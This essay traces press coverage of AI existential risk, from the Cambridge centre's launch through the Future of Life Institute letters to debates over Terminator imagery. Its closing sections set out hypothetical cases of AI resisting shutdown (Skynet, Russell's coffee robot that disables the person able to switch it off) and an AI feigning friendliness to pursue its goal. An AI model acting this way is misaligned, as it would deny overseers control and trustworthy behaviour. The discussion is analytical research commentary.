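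Manfred's count also can't show how many of the stories were mocking, because it included passing references to the film as well as jokes. One entry was a Guardian article by Rees himself, one of the centre's founders. Another commenter pointed out that the Terminator appeared only in the header, and that the article was a short, clear description of existential risk with no science fiction, which dealt more with other dangers than with AI.

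Most of the jokes in the news reports were mild. Reporters called the founders "boffins", an affectionate and slightly condescending British word for scientists. ITPro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* mentioned a "Terminator-style threat", then quoted Price on intelligence escaping the constraints of biology. The open letter in *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche* was much more openly mocking, but it appeared on a comics and culture blog.

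The angriest comments on LessWrong were about an article in *The Sunday Times* and had nothing to do with robots. The journalist had interviewed Yudkowsky and portrayed him as thinking that a norm against killing babies would be easy to program into a machine. Readers thought this seriously misrepresented him. Muehlhauser pointed out the mistake to the journalist, who denied making one. Ó hÉigeartaigh said people at the Oxford institute were "not too impressed" with the article either, but noted that its more controversial statements were the journalist's own opinions.

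He was still pleased with the launch and thought it was good that the term "existential risk" was getting out at all. betterthanwell agreed and guessed that the number of people who had heard the term had doubled a few times that day. They had not heard of the centre until an hour before writing the post, although news of it had appeared on LessWrong in April.

Rees was happier still, saying in a WNYC Studios radio interview that he had been "amazed at the generally positive response" to a big newspaper article about the centre. The interview opened with a clip from *The Terminator*. When the presenter, Brooke Gladstone, remarked that the media love stories of imminent destruction, Rees added that they especially loved ones with pictures of robots and the Terminator, and she admitted she had fallen for it. Rees used the exchange to argue that the centre was needed because somebody had to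 work out which risks deserved attention and which merely made good stories. He said he hoped the probability of a "runaway computer catastrophe" was zero, but did not know.

Later coverage went beyond robots. When The Independent wrote about the centre in September 2013, Rees spoke about damage to the biosphere and error or terror by small groups in an interconnected world.

### What happened to the centre

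If ridicule leads to dismissal, the people who saw these headlines should have been reluctant to join the centre, fund it or consult it.

Price told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that the founders had chosen very well-respected advisers "to counter any perception of flakiness". The physicist Stephen Hawking, the economist Partha Dasgupta, the zoologist Robert May and the geneticist George Church were among the 26 scientists who signed up. The South China Morning Post's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* treated the advisers' calibre as a sign of how seriously people were taking the issue, which was the effect Price wanted.

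Officials were interested too. The scientific attaché to Germany's government approached the centre in October 2013, less than a year after the headlines, and the two sides held a meeting on existential risk in September 2014. In Britain, the government chief scientific adviser's annual report for 2014 included a case study on existential risk by Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists consultations with members of the British, German, Swiss, Singaporean and American governments, on subjects from technology policy to counter-terrorism.

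Funding took longer, and in April 2015 the centre still had no physical home. Hebden described it as a network of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh told her it was a misconception that a university "just gives you money" for a centre with famous founders. By then grants and individual donors had provided enough for three postdoctoral researchers. His curriculum vitae lists £1.8 million for the main project on managing extreme technological risks, £0.8 million for a companion project and £0.3 million for work on the global environment. The main project ran from October 2015 to September 2018 with support from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose project page, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, mentions the possibility that AI might take the power to do catastrophic harm "out of our hands altogether".

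Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*, reported that the centre then grew quickly, from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. It had funds for most of its planned work until mid-2018 and links with British government departments, and it had begun discussions with parts of the United Nations. The team was still trying to make concern about existential risk more reputable internationally, so they did not think the reputation problem was solved.

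The best evidence that the robot headlines did not lead funders to dismiss the centre is a later grant for AI research, since a funder embarrassed by the headlines could have supported only the centre's work on disease and climate. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust for a separate centre on the future of AI. Price became its director, and the university had developed the proposal with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The new centre was to look at AI more broadly, including its benefits and near-term effects, but he said it would build on the older centre's work on the risks of high-level AI.

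The original centre also lasted. CSER's *Fundraising Success* announced a grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching money from other donors, for research from 2019 to 2024. The centre's leaders described this as a shift from a "start-up" to an established research group. According to CSER's *About us*, the full-time team grew to fourteen, and the centre became part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023. The institute still listed it as one of its three centres in 2026.

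These sources are biased, because fundraisers announce the grants they win and rarely the ones they lose. The first postdocs arrived nearly three years after the headlines, and some funder may have turned the centre down because of a Terminator picture. The centre's updates mention no such case, and Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes the slow start to universities expecting centres to raise their own money. The centre was also led by the Astronomer Royal and a Cambridge professor, so it could survive jokes that might ruin a small organisation without university backing. By the time the large grants arrived, well-known people outside the centre had also started to warn about AI. The Cambridge case is therefore evidence that a respected institution could be ridiculed and still win funding, but not that the ridicule did no harm.

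### The Guardian feature

In 2014 *The Guardian*'s weekend magazine ran a long feature on the centre. Its title called the founders a "scientific A-Team" and mentioned a "paperclip apocalypse". The photographer, Tonks, wanted to place an article about technology "within a traditional setting", and took the portraits in the gardens of Trinity College and in Rees's office. Without using robots, the portraits gave the magazine the contrast between old Cambridge and a wild future that Sandberg had said journalists wanted.

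Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posted on LessWrong as Sean_o_h and was by then helping to run the centre, had been closely involved in the article and described what went wrong in a discussion titled *[LINK] Article in the Guardian about CSER, mentions MIRI and paperclip AI*. He said he and his colleagues had been lucky with earlier journalists, who knew a lot about science and technology. This one was conscientious and asked for background reading, but found the ideas hard to follow. He also thought the newspaper had sent an interviewer who disliked technology for social reasons, such as the effect of social media on people's values, whereas the people being interviewed were worried about catastrophes.

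The interviews came out better than he expected. He was less happy with a set of catastrophic scenarios that the newspaper had asked him to write, because the published versions left out many of his qualifiers. His draft said that scientists opposed using geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, without thorough study and wider public involvement, but that worsening climate change might create strong pressure to use it. The example of a modified virus was much more extreme in print than in his draft.

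He had tried to prevent this by asking the newspaper to make clear that these were worst cases worth studying, not likely events, and that each might have only a 1 per cent chance of happening. He explained that airline passengers would not accept a 1 per cent chance of a crash, and that the centre's job was to find the plausible risks and reduce that 1 per cent to 0.00001 per cent. He thought the article only "sort-of" conveyed this. It kept the basic claims but dropped the qualifiers, which made the claims sound like predictions.

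The mistake about AI was different. The journalist took the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about the danger of a trivial goal, as a literal doomsday concern. In it, an AI built to make paperclips keeps making more until it has used up everything people need. Ó hÉigeartaigh had mentioned it briefly in conversation, after struggling to explain why people couldn't simply outsmart something smarter than they were, and never expected it to be taken literally. He thought it looked "very silly" in print, "possibly deliberately so".

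He and his colleagues were considering whether to accept only opportunities where they could write the material themselves, or could see and edit the final version. He added that MIRI had cut back significantly on its dealings with the media and that this seemed "on the whole sensible". This is better evidence for the fear of ridicule than anything MIRI wrote about its change of strategy in 2013, because an insider had seen his subject look silly in a national newspaper and was thinking about restricting reporters' access. But looking silly was only part of his complaint. He concluded that explaining the subject is hard, that experience with expert journalists is poor preparation for others, and that reasonable claims become unreasonable when editors remove the qualifiers. These problems could also arise with an entirely serious article.

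Writing the article oneself also has limits, as Rees's header showed. Price wrote about the centre himself for *The New York Times*. The LessWrong reader who posted *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* was glad that the subject was getting mainstream attention, but complained that the newspaper's commenters all missed the point or repeated stock opinions.

The Oxford institute took a less drastic approach. It was still doing a lot of interviews, but for a couple of years its staff had been building a list of "safe hands" journalists, whom they trusted to report the subject well. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that their publicity had improved as a result and varied less in quality. He gave no figures, and the coverage may have improved for other reasons. One reader had similarly suggested that researchers turn away writers who already know what they are going to say and accept those who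 make a real effort to understand, even if they are not very good at it. Another, who had worked in public relations for most of a decade, advised answering serious articles with blog posts and videos, so that an interview was never the only account of the centre's views.

LessWrong readers liked the feature more than Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared. One called it by far the most positive and least sensational coverage of existential risk from an outsider, and said the previous two articles had been about 30 per cent Terminator references. Another thought it was the first article to make the work itself sound high-status. The person who started the discussion defended the paperclips, because newcomers can more easily imagine an AI that turns America into paperclips than one that converts the whole universe. Ó hÉigeartaigh said he was reassured but still bothered by the tone. He quoted a commenter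 on the newspaper's site who had found the article offensively light, as if to say "Ha ha, those professors!" LessWrong readers already sympathised with the centre, so their approval is weak evidence of how the wider public reacted. But he had also asked a couple of friends who knew nothing about the field, and they too came away with a better impression than he had expected.

Ó hÉigeartaigh leaned towards letting the article "quietly slip away", but he kept giving interviews. In 2015, while the centre was hiring its first postdocs, he spoke to The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, for *Real guardians of the galaxy*. The editors illustrated it with an asteroid. It mentioned the Terminator once, in a sentence explaining that the centre's concerns about AI might seem more mundane, and he was able to say that most of the dangers the centre would study had a low probability.

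## Killer-robot pictures and mockery in the coverage of 2014 to 2016

Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, both advisers to the Cambridge centre, warned the public about AI in 2014. Because both men were famous, several editors put a photograph of one of them at the top of the page instead of a robot. Journalists kept making jokes and film references, though in some cases the speaker had made them first.

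### Hawking's film and Musk's demon

In May 2014 Hawking wrote about AI with Stuart Russell and two physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Their article in The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*, opened with the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, which MIRI had hoped would bring it readers, even though the four scientists worried that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction". They wrote that doing so might be the worst mistake in history. They asked whether people would just promise to leave the lights on if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades. The newspaper illustrated the article with a photograph of Hawking.

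Other outlets reported the article in different tones. UPI's news agency story, *Stephen Hawking* (2014), repeated the warning without a joke. On the blog Neatorama, Alex (2014) opened *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence* with the joke that Hawking "ain't afraid of no black holes", but then gave readers the article's argument by quoting the passage about machines that might outsmart financial markets and manipulate human leaders.

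Musk's warnings that October drew more film references. Geier (2014) opened a *Fortune* article, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, with HAL, Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix*, and wrote that Musk thought this science fiction might become reality. Geier then quoted Musk on a machine that keeps improving itself and has a harmful "utility function", the technical term for what a system tries to maximise. This is close to the argument Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been making for years.

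Two weeks later, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. The comparison was a poor choice, because Sandberg had used demons in 2012 as his example of a risk that nobody would pay to study.

Some coverage played up Musk's comparison of AI research to "summoning the demon." HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* wondered whether he believed what he was saying or wanted to rile people up. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* suggested that he was getting into the Halloween spirit. It also recalled that Hawking's essay had set off arguments about robots enslaving people, which Hawking and his co-authors had not mentioned. International Business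 Times' headline, *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola*, contrasted Musk's warning with more familiar dangers in the news that autumn.

Other outlets treated Musk with respect. Fox News' *Elon Musk says we are summoning the demon with artificial intelligence* was a plain report with a photograph of Musk, although Fox had used two film pictures for its 2012 story about the Cambridge centre. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* flatteringly likened Musk to Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes the superhero Iron Man, and said that when such a person worries about AI, "the world listens". It also reported Musk's own film reference, that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" beside what was possible.

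AI risk researchers could not have prevented this coverage by refusing interviews. Musk was a businessman who chose his own comparisons, and reporters would have quoted him whatever MIRI or the Oxford institute did.

### The reviews of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a long philosophical argument about AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, also came out in 2014. Tom Chivers, who reviewed it for *The Telegraph*, recalled years later that most people in the media had not really understood it and had compared it with Skynet and the Terminator. He gave no examples or numbers, and his account makes his own review look better by comparison. But he was a journalist describing other journalists, and he had no obvious reason to defend Bostrom's field.

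Some people from the community around LessWrong emailed Chivers after his review because he had understood the book. He began talking to them, interviewed Yudkowsky for an article in 2016, and later wrote a book about AI risk and the people who worry about it.

Chivers found those people, including Yudkowsky, wary of him while he was researching it, and thought that suspicion of journalists was probably wise. He thought many of them said whatever seemed true to them without considering how it sounded, had met a lot of angry reactions as a result, and saw journalists as an extension of those reactions. If he was right, they were wary because they feared hostility towards their opinions in general, and a promise to leave out the Terminator would not have reassured them much.

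### A mild letter and its headlines

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others founded in 2014, held its first conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept the media out to encourage candour. They also applied the Chatham House Rule, which the institute explained as meaning that nobody would share a participant's talk or statements without permission. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

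Many participants worked for Google, its subsidiary DeepMind or other technology companies, and employees of rival firms have reasons other than fear of ridicule for not wanting reporters present. The secrecy was also temporary. Within a week, the Institute sought publicity for the conference's main product, an open letter, and it later put the programme, many of the speakers' slides and a group photograph online.

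The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is mild. It says that AI has enormous potential benefits, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty, and that it is important to gain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It recommends more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention robots, superintelligence or extinction. An accompanying document on research priorities does discuss the possibility of losing control of AI, among many nearer-term problems.

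On the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) began with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though Statt thought it was decades away. BBC News' headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong, because the letter's signatories wanted research to expand. The article itself correctly described the pledge as one to make sure that AI benefits people, and covered the signatories' hopes for medicine and concerns about jobs. It also had a video of Hawking at the top and a subheading that read "Rampant AI", and it ended with his warning to the BBC the month before that AI could "spell the end of the human race".

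Both headlines were serious. Jokes appeared elsewhere, and not always alongside the worst distortions. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) ran the line "*Cough* Don't enslave us *cough*" under its headline. In a footnote, an editor noted that the actor Morgan Freeman, who sat on the Institute's advisory board, had not signed, and asked "Whose side is he on?" But the reporter also described the letter as "considerably more upbeat" than Hawking's and Musk's earlier warnings, which was not clear from the BBC's headline. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans* summarised the proposal as a plan to avoid building "mechanized Horsemen of the Apocalypse". In a picture caption, the popular science site IFLScience said that leading thinkers wanted to "prevent the creation of terminators".

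Some coverage was sober. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported that the signatories wanted to study weapons that might kill indiscriminately, legal liability for self-driving cars and the loss of control over AI. These are examples, and only the later content analyses of AI news can indicate how common each kind of coverage was.

That week Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked the BBC and CNET. The writer called the BBC's headline a "falsehood", complained that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter, and accused reporters of choosing headlines that bring to mind "skeletal androids stomping human skulls underfoot". Neither headline mentions an android, and the Terminator image was the writer's own.

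Selman, who had contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the hysteria journalists were spreading and to raise nearer concerns, such as the risk that a mortgage company's software might break privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. He objected that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", which was "not that big of a worry for us". The magazine also spoke to Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the Institute's founders, who was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people trying to build something beneficial.

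The rebuttal also misled its readers, by understating the concern about superintelligence. The writer said that researchers who were extremely concerned about it were "in the extreme minority", and contrasted science with "superstition couched in scientific jargon". But Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tallinn had signed the letter, and The Register had quoted the Institute's stated aim of reducing "existential risks facing humanity". Soon afterwards Musk committed $10 million for the Institute to distribute as grants for research on keeping AI beneficial. The writer then added an update admitting they had underplayed the Institute's interest in superintelligence. CNET exaggerated the letter, but its headline came closer than the rebuttal did to what some of the best-known signatories feared.

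This complicates the charge that reporters reduced the letter to a single worry. The Institute had written a text that people with very different worries could sign, and reporters focused instead on the worry that made the best story, which they found in real statements by Hawking and Musk. The Institute also listed both the BBC and CNET stories as sample coverage under its own notice, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), so embarrassment did not stop it from sending readers to them.

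### When killer robots were the subject

On 28 July 2015 researchers presented another open letter from the Institute at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. In it, more than 1,000 people in AI and robotics called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for such a ban already called these weapons killer robots. The phrase was a blunt name for the letter's subject, so a headline about killer robots did not oversimplify the researchers' argument.

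A Human Rights Watch intern listed 1,821 articles about the letter, 594 of them in English, for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015). The total is inflated by reprints of the same agency stories and by announcements that Hawking would answer questions on Reddit. The headlines varied widely. BuzzFeed had "Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want To Save Us From The Terminators", and ABC News described them as saving the world from killer robots. The British tabloid the *Mirror* warned of "racist killer robots" in ethnic cleansing campaigns. *The New York Times* wrote of a ban on "military robots", and *The Wall Street Journal* of "artificial intelligence weapons".

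*The Guardian* illustrated its story about a call to ban autonomous weapons with a still from a Terminator film. The caption in Transcend Media Service's reprint, *Musk, Wozniak and Hawking Urge Ban on Warfare AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), describes autonomous weapons "as depicted within the Terminator sci-fi franchise". The picture is easier to defend here than in stories about the Cambridge centre, because a Terminator is an armed machine that finds and kills people by itself.

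But readers had heard from the same people about a different danger only six months earlier, and some coverage mixed the two. The website LiveScience ran the headline "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over". WGBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) described the July letter as a forceful statement of concerns already aired in January. The Conversation's *We must stop killer robots before they are built* supported the ban and also cited Musk's and Hawking's warnings about the danger of AI to mankind, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's view that people would be fine as the robots' pets.

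Autonomous weapons and AI with conflicting goals are problems that need different solutions. Governments could ban autonomous weapons completely and still face an unarmed civilian AI whose goals conflict with theirs. Someone who has learned from the headlines that the danger is armed robots may reasonably conclude that a treaty would deal with it. Journalists confused the two problems partly because the same institute had published both letters, and many of the same famous people had signed each.

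### Trying to keep the robots out

In *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay for the website Edge, the Institute's president, Tegmark (2015), complained that many journalists seemed "incapable of writing an AI-article without a picture of a gun-toting robot". He invited readers to look at the January letter and wonder how reporters could, within a day, call it "apocalyptic" and a warning of "a robot uprising". In 2018, Yudkowsky complained about pictures too.

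Tegmark's explanation was that fear raises advertising revenue and television ratings. He was accusing journalists of frightening people, not of mocking researchers. Scaremongering came first in his list of eight ill-informed views that he thought were drowning out a sober research agenda. The other seven were mostly reasons for ignoring the problem, such as the belief that superhuman AI is impossible or that machines don't have goals. He argued against these views and did not attribute them to the pictures.

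Max Tegmark kept giving interviews. One of them, Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, was illustrated with a robot arm. The interviewer called him "a compelling thinker" and quoted him at length, so he got a respectful hearing despite the robot in the headline.

Russell tried to bargain with editors. When Danny Fortson of *The Times* of London interviewed him around the publication of his book *Human Compatible*, Russell said he would not give an interview "until you agree not to put a Terminator on it". This is a clear case of a leading researcher limiting his dealings with the press because of killer-robot imagery. But he still talked at length, about gorillas, King Midas and an AI that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs.

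Fortson found the request "a tad ironic". In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute had released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and members of Congress and explode in their faces. Russell could reply that the film was about weapons he believed engineers could already build, and that the Terminator misrepresents his other concern, about machines that pursue badly chosen goals. That distinction is sound, but it is hard to expect picture editors to observe it when the same professor is known for both warnings and has made a frightening film about one of them.

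Russell's condition also applied only to interviews he agreed to give. *The Times* had recently illustrated a review of his book with a Terminator, as Fortson admitted at the end of the article. Russell had no veto over reviews, and would not have gained one by refusing to speak to the newspaper.

### Mars and the Luddite Award

Some of the most memorable mockery came from inside the AI profession. Andrew Ng had built AI systems at Google and was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and the colony might then become crowded and polluted, but nobody could do anything productive about it now.

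Ng backed the joke by arguing that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, since translation software had been trained on far more text than any human could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse. He saw no path from the software his colleagues were writing to software that turned evil, and worried more about jobs. The interviewer pressed him on whether things might be different in forty years, and noted that he did not answer.

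By March 2016 Ng had a shorter version. According to Fortune (2016), he said at a conference in San Francisco that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He did not object to other people setting up committees to study the question, but did not want to sit on one. In both versions Ng replaced the researchers' argument with something easier to refute. They were not predicting that software would turn evil, and most of them were not talking about robots. This oversimplification probably did more harm coming from one of the best-known engineers in the field than it would have from a reporter.

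Lobbyists joined in the mockery. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gives an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas, named after the English workers who smashed mechanised looms in the early nineteenth century. In December 2015 it announced ten nominees (ITIF 2015). One was "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, and another was advocates of a ban on killer robots. ITIF named Hawking in both entries. The alarmists won with 27 per cent after a month of public voting, though the announcement in January 2016 did not give the total number of votes.

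Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, accepted that Musk and Hawking were pioneers and not personally Luddites. But he complained in ITIF (2016) that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would frighten policymakers and the public into withdrawing support for AI research. Ng made a similar claim on Quora, writing in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that fears of "evil killer AI" were already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

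Atkinson and Ng, then, both believed that people in power were taking the warnings seriously or soon would. The argument for staying out of the press is that ridicule makes officials stop listening, but these critics ridiculed the concern because they thought officials were listening too much. They may have exaggerated its influence to justify their attacks, and neither named a policy or budget that had changed. Still, they would have had little reason to complain about a concern that everyone had already dismissed as a joke.

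Some journalists took the researchers' side and mocked the think tank. Blum's *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future* listed Musk's rockets and electric cars before introducing "noted retrograde thinker, um, Stephen Hawking". A writer for Gizmodo Australia was "perturbed" that a list of neo-Luddites included people worried about AI.

The award also spread the confusion between the two letters. Blum thought Musk and Hawking had been named alarmists for signing the July letter, although ITIF had a separate entry for that. In *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, published in *The Independent*, Bolton (2016) wrote that the July letter had warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators, but that letter was about weapons.

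### Who joined in and who kept away

More than 70 people had signed the January letter when it came out, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Russell, Horvitz, the president of AAAI and all three founders of DeepMind. Their signatures don't show whether headlines put anyone off, because they signed before the headlines appeared. The later signatures are better evidence. The Register counted more than 150 a day later, and the total eventually passed 8,000. The final list includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI.

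Signing committed them to very little. Selman signed a letter about robust and beneficial AI, and in the same week told Popular Science that superintelligence was a job for "a few people", much as a handful of physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. The list shows that thousands of people, many of them leading researchers, were willing to put their names next to Musk's and Hawking's during a run of alarming headlines, but not that they thought AI might cause human extinction. Musk's $10 million is stronger evidence on funding, because it came within days of those headlines and paid for research on the subject itself. But he was already convinced, and his public talk of demons suggests that ridicule didn't deter him.

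Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) drew on Scott Alexander's survey of prominent researchers' published opinions. Alexander found that researchers who believed in the danger and those who were sceptical of it both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, without panic or bans. He had looked for researchers with strong public statements, so his survey can't show what a typical researcher thought, or whether anyone had kept quiet to avoid embarrassment.

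Those who kept away gave various reasons. Ng would not join a committee because he thought the problem was centuries off. Selman thought people who had worked in AI for decades understood better than newcomers how hard it is to scale a system up, and that unlimited computing power would not necessarily produce a sudden jump in ability. Both men disliked the coverage, or the celebrities in it, but neither said films or jokes had kept him from considering the argument.

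The Future of Life Institute did worry about lasting damage. *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016), published in April, replied to two articles in the online magazine *Slate*. In one of them, Adam Elkus used extracts from a single interview with Russell to accuse him of ignoring whose values an AI should learn, a question Russell regularly raised in his talks. Conn argued that a rebuttal comes too late, after "seeds of doubt" are in readers' minds, and that raising money for a field becomes harder if the public develops a distaste for it. Those two points are nearly the whole case for fearing bad coverage, but Conn gave no example of a lost grant, and Elkus's article had no killer robots in it. *Slate* published a fairer interview with Russell two days later. Conn asked journalists to do better research and did not advise scientists to avoid them.

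Roboticists had more cause to resent the pictures, since they built robots. Robohub's *Lessons from Brexit and learning to better communicate robotics research and innovation* described newspapers that "can't get enough of THAT picture of the Terminator", and robotics and AI researchers who were desperate to avoid what had happened to genetically modified crops, which opponents had called "Frankenstein foods" and much of Europe rejected. These researchers were afraid that the public would take the Terminator seriously and turn against their work. *Robotics* (2015), a comment in *Nature* by four researchers, includes a section by Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, titled "Shape the debate, don't shy from it", which suggests that some of her colleagues were avoiding the debate.

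## The dispute over disowning the film comparison, 2018 to 2022

By 2018 several of the people who complained about Terminator pictures were giving interviews anyway. Soon afterwards Russell bargained with an editor over the illustration. Others told interview audiences that AI risk was nothing like the films. If these people feared ridicule, the fear affected what they said but didn't stop them from speaking. In 2022 two writers argued that denying the likeness was a mistake, mainly because much of it is real.

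MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018) is the transcript of a long podcast. More than an hour in, Harris, a neuroscientist and popular author, brought up the Terminator to dismiss "a cartoon fear", the idea that AI would turn spontaneously malicious and send armies of robots to attack people. He thought nobody held this view and that critics used it as a straw man. He granted that some path might lead to such armies, but said the concern was about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. He added that nobody sensible on his side imagined that computer chips would break the laws of physics and acquire a wish to harm people.

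In Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, recommended a different film comparison, the part of Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom floods the workshop without rebelling, because extra water makes it more certain that the cauldron is full. This explains a badly specified goal better than a killer robot does, but the scene shows only water damage, so the speaker still has to explain why anyone would die.

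Dylan Matthews of the news site Vox rejected the film comparison in a 2019 headline: "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." His colleague Kelsey Piper complained about the films on a Vox podcast in March 2021, after the host, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the threat was real. She thought the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison. She gave a reason to expect that the films did harm, but no example of it. The argument for avoiding the press is based on the assumption that journalists will reduce AI risk to killer robots, which these two journalists were trying to prevent.

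### What Skynet wants

skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, argued that the film's plot rests on the same two claims as the real concern, about AI's power and its goals. A speaker who starts by rejecting the comparison undermines something the listener has already understood correctly.

Harris and Piper had objected to the idea of machines that come to hate people. skluug checked the films' dialogue and found no hatred in it. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that the defence computers "saw all people as a threat" and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the second, Skynet fights back when its operators try to pull the plug, the passage Yglesias had played to Piper. skluug suspected that some critics were remembering *The Matrix*, in which a machine makes an impassioned speech calling humanity a plague.

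skluug called Skynet's behaviour a case of instrumental convergence. As *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines the idea, some goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals. Someone who knows nothing about what an agent ultimately wants can therefore still predict some of what it will try to get along the way. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom did most to establish this. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), Omohundro argued in 2008 that any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody has to program these drives into it.

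In a conversation with Harris that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky described explorers who find an enormous machine on an alien planet, with high-amperage superconductors inside. Even without knowing the machine's purpose, they can guess that an intelligent mind designed it, because so many purposes call for using energy efficiently. He thought deception was similarly useful for many purposes. A conman who wants only money still deceives people to get it, even if he takes no pleasure in their false beliefs. An AI that wanted only paperclips would likewise have a reason to seem friendly.

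Russell's example was a robot that fetches coffee, which has a reason to stop people from switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In an online debate in 2019 he turned this into a small mathematical problem. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee, a person has some probability *p* of switching it off first, and the robot can press a button that switches off the person. If nothing else can go wrong, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it doesn't press the button and with probability 1 if it does. If pressing the button carries no penalty, doing so is the best policy for any *p* above zero, and the robot doesn't need to feel hatred or fear to choose it.

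Russell was answering the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter but rejected the idea of an accidental takeover. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, their article in Scientific American, also took the films to be about self-preservation and argued that this was the films' mistake. They wrote that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, but that AI systems never went through natural selection and so don't need one. Russell's robot is a good reply to this, since it resists being switched off without having such an instinct. LeCun then objected that nobody clever enough to build a very powerful machine would be stupid enough to give it such a goal without safeguards, and Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. Both objections concern how Russell set up the problem and don't refute his solution to it.

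A later sceptical essay, *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, also describes Skynet's war as an attempt to stop people from shutting it down. Even people who disagree about the danger from AI therefore agree about Skynet's motive, and skluug was right on that narrow point.

The dialogue doesn't fully support calling that motive instrumental convergence. The lines skluug quoted could describe a machine that resists shutdown because it has a task to finish, or one that values its own existence for its own sake. The second film also makes self-awareness a turning point, whereas Russell's robot doesn't have to be aware of anything.

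Philosophers have also questioned whether an AI's wish to survive would lead it to exterminate people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival may help an agent with one of its goals without helping with all of them together, and that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that degree matters too, since most people sometimes pursue money but far fewer rob a bank to get it. Skynet goes from seeing a threat to exterminating everyone in a microsecond, so the film resembles the researchers' argument even at the step that critics find weakest.

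### The case against denying it

skluug objected on two grounds to disowning the film for fear of sounding silly. The first was honesty: a speaker should care whether a statement is true before considering its effect on the audience. skluug suspected motivated reasoning, not deliberate deceit. The second was that the denial doesn't work. People find the film silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and that is the part the researchers believe. Listeners who hear that AI risk is not like *Terminator*, and then hear a description that sounds exactly like it, will wonder whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something.

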